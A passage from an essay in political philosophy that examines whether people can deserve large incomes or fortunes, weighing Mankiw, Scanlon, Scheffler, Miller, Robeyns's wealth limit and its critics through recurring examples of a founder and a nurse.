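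This is a good argument for some transfers, but it makes help depend on what other people happen to care about, as with someone too disabled to work. In a blog post reprinted in *Must-Read* (DeLong 2016), the economist Noah Smith imagines a man called Mike who can't get physical therapy. Mike can't afford insurance, and the government has cancelled Medicaid, its health programme for the poor, because it isn't part of anyone's "just deserts". The example is a little unfair to Mankiw, who could defend Medicaid as he defends other transfers, but only if enough taxpayers wanted Mike to have therapy.

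The argument also doesn't show why the founder in particular should pay. If people should pay only for what benefits them, a founder who doesn't care about poverty should pay nothing towards relieving it, while a compassionate nurse should pay something.

Mankiw's reasoning may also justify more redistribution than he wants. He takes the idea from Lester Thurow's 1971 article "The Income Distribution as a Pure Public Good". As the title suggests, people can care about the whole distribution of income, not only about poverty. If most people would pay something to live in a more equal society, narrowing the gap between the founder and everyone else is a public good too. Mankiw could say that a wish for equality shouldn't count, but he would have to explain why it differs from a wish for less poverty.

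The reason for the tax is that it satisfies people's preferences, which is an appeal to consequences and not to desert. Mankiw doesn't contradict himself by making this appeal, since he never claimed that consequences are irrelevant. But if the discomfort well-off people feel when they see poverty is a reason to tax the founder, the hunger of the poor should be a stronger reason.

### Non-utilitarians who reject economic desert

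Scanlon isn't a utilitarian, but he also denies that anyone deserves high pay. He builds on Feinberg, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that people basically deserve only attitudes, such as approval or gratitude. They deserve treatment only because it is a fitting way to express those attitudes. A student's work deserves approval, and an A expresses it. On this view, a defender of the founder has to show that $60 million is the fitting way to express her customers' gratitude. That looks difficult, because a letter or a prize can express gratitude too, and a shorter patent would have cut her fortune without making anyone less grateful.

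In a passage that appears in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Scanlon reads Rawls as arguing that "mere scarcity is not a desert basis at all". This is a simpler point than the one many readers take to be Rawls's reason for rejecting desert, that nobody deserves her talents. Suppose two surgeons are equally skilled and work equally hard, but one earns twice as much because few people in her country can do the same operation. It is difficult to say what she did to deserve the difference. If there are good reasons to pay extra for scarce talents, such as efficiency, and the system is just, she is entitled to the extra money, but her claim comes from the rules of an institution, not from desert.

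A defender of desert can reply that the surgeon deserves more for what she contributes, and that scarcity matters only because it makes her contribution larger. Where surgeons are few, her patients would die without her. This is plausible, but it brings back the problem of the two pianists, since by this measure her contribution would fall sharply if a second surgeon moved to town. Scanlon's argument is strong against anyone who measures contribution by marginal product. It is weaker against someone who thinks both surgeons deserve to be well paid for curing people, however many others could have done it.

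Scheffler argues more generally that desert depends only on facts about the deserving person, while a just income depends on what everyone else has. Suppose the nurse earns $80,000 in a country where cleaners earn a decent wage, and would do the same work for the same pay in a country where cleaners go hungry. The facts about her are the same in both, but in the second country it may be unjust for her to keep so much. Scheffler concludes that individual desert can't be what makes shares just.

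Miller replies that desert is often comparative, which he says explains, for example, why pay gaps between men and women are unjust. This is a good answer to Scheffler's claim about desert, but it doesn't show that desert alone determines what the nurse should earn, because need may still explain why she should have less in the second country.

Miller's more important reply is that desert should apply mainly to the basic structure of society, meaning its main economic and legal institutions. In his view, we should choose the structure that we predict is most likely to reward people broadly as they deserve. He thinks Sidgwick and Rawls were wrong to assume that a society guided by desert would have to work out what each person should receive, which they showed a market economy can't do. Hiring committees and managers who set pay would still have to judge individuals more directly.

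This seems to be the most defensible form of economic desert that doesn't depend on incentives. It gives a legislature a reason to break up monopolies and prevent discrimination, even if total well-being would stay the same.

But Miller's argument does little to support the founder's claim to her $60 million. Suppose one country gives inventors twenty-year patents and taxes high incomes at 60%, while another gives ten-year patents and taxes them at 40%. Both may reward useful work about equally well, yet the founder could end up with very different sums. She could use Miller's argument to object to a country that paid inventors nothing, but neither of these countries does that. Miller suspects that philosophers dislike desert partly because company bosses have used it to justify inflated salaries.

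### Can anyone deserve a vast fortune?

In *The Case for Capping Wealth at $10 Million*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2024) writes that "no one deserves to be a multimillionaire". She defends *limitarianism*, the view that personal wealth should have an upper limit. She would set the legal limit at around $10 million, and thinks people in countries with a proper safety net should voluntarily keep no more than $1 million. In a later lecture, *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, Robeyns (2025) lists six reasons for a limit, including poverty, democracy and the environment, and calls the argument about desert the most fundamental philosophically.

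Robeyns accepts that people can deserve unequal incomes because of differences in hours worked, the burdens of the job, and exceptional effort or risk. But she thinks great fortunes depend mostly on luck and on what earlier generations built, so people who became very rich by working hard deserve only "a decent amount of money".

Arithmetic supports her about the largest fortunes. A billion dollars is 12,500 years of the nurse's salary. Suppose someone works twice the nurse's hours for forty years, and each hour takes five times as much effort. If pay should be proportional to effort, that person deserves ten times what the nurse earns in those forty years, or $32 million. Even with these generous assumptions, that is only about 3% of a billion dollars. It is also more than three times Robeyns's limit, so the argument is much stronger against billionaires than against people with $15 million.

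Even if nobody deserves a fortune, it also doesn't follow that nobody should have one. Arguing that the rich should not be rich because they don't deserve it repeats the mistake of the blogger, who inferred that the poor should stay poor because they don't deserve more. Although the lottery winner did nothing to deserve his millions, he hasn't done anything to deserve losing them. If Robeyns is right about desert, she has removed one objection to a limit on wealth, but she still needs a positive reason for it. The reasons she gives elsewhere, such as the influence of money on elections, mostly concern consequences.

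Arnet (2025), in *Should There Be Billionaires?*, uses the point about desert in this more modest way. He argues that billionaires owe their success to luck and the legal system, so there is no special obstacle to taxing them, and then looks for reasons to do so. One is that taking a billion dollars from Jeff Bezos would hardly affect how he lives but could give 10,000 people $100,000 each. Arnet's argument from luck is less modest, because if nobody earned the trait of being hardworking, as he says, the nurse would not deserve her pay either.

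The number itself has drawn criticism. An article from the Hoover Institution raises the question of where deserved wealth ends, using the example of Bernie Sanders, the American senator and self-described socialist, who made money from a popular book. Billionaires also sell things that people want to buy, so if Sanders deserves to keep what he earned and they don't, there must be a dividing line somewhere. Robeyns could answer that desert can diminish gradually, and that a law may still need a precise figure, as it does for the voting age.

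Robeyns's own figure is harder to defend on grounds of desert. It comes from an estimate of how much money people can use to live well, which has no obvious connection with what they did. An heir with $9 million is under the limit and may deserve none of it. *Limitarianism and relative thresholds* (2025) makes a broader version of this criticism, arguing that a fixed limit based on "full flourishing" doesn't match the reasons Robeyns gives for having one. The influence of money on politics, for example, probably depends more on the gaps in wealth between people than on whether anyone exceeds a fixed amount.

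The best-known reply to Robeyns hardly mentions desert. In *Wealth Without Limits*, Flanigan and Freiman (2022) argue that billionaires are usually better placed than public officials to help the poor, and that corporate leaders tend to be more accountable to their fellow citizens. In an interview with Mohamed in *Don't hate billionaires like Jeff Bezos*, they say that people who get rich in markets do it by "baking more pie". They also say that poverty is objectionable but the gap between rich and poor isn't, and that higher taxes may harm the poor by slowing growth.

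If all this is true, it is a good reason to let billionaires keep their money, but it doesn't show that they deserve it. It would also stop being a reason if a government learned to spend money better than they do. Flanigan and Freiman point out that much American tax revenue goes to middle-class retirees and not to the poor. A fair comparison also depends on how much the rich give away. Suppose the government would spend $200,000 of an extra $1 million in tax on the poor, while the founder would give them $50,000 if she kept the money. Leaving aside what happens to the rest, each dollar she gives would have to do four times as much good as a dollar the government spends on the poor to match the good done by taxing her.

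Flanigan and Freiman also say that we can't tell from a fortune's size whether it is fair, because we need to know how its owner got it. This is a better answer to Robeyns, and it doesn't depend on consequences. But someone who bought and sold fairly may be entitled to a fortune without deserving it, so this argument supports the entitlement reading more than the desert reading.

Incentives are a more serious problem for a strict limit. In *Limitarianism and its limits* (2025), the economist Jean Drèze finds Robeyns's case against extreme wealth persuasive, but thinks her response to arguments from incentives is not fully satisfactory. A strict limit works like a 100% tax on everything above it. The formula for the top tax rate never gives 100% if people respond to taxes at all, because a slightly lower rate would raise more money for the poor. A limit of $10 million wouldn't have stopped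 the founder, who would have started her company for $5 million, but it might stop someone who faces a large risk of getting nothing. Robeyns can say that protecting democracy is worth some lost revenue, but that is again an argument about consequences.

Some defenders claim that billionaires can deserve their money. An article from the Niskanen Center distinguishes the deserving rich, who create wealth, from the undeserving rich, who extract it from others. Its example is Gary Michelson, a spinal surgeon who holds hundreds of patents on medical devices and procedures and is worth an estimated $1.8 billion. The article suggests that someone can deserve a fortune by improving a huge number of lives and keeping only a tiny share of the value they create. Michelson certainly has a better claim than an heir or a monopolist. But his fortune equals 22,500 years of the nurse's salary, so neither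 effort nor hardship could justify it. Only his contribution could justify it, and only if Baumann's missing function rises in step with the number of people who benefit.
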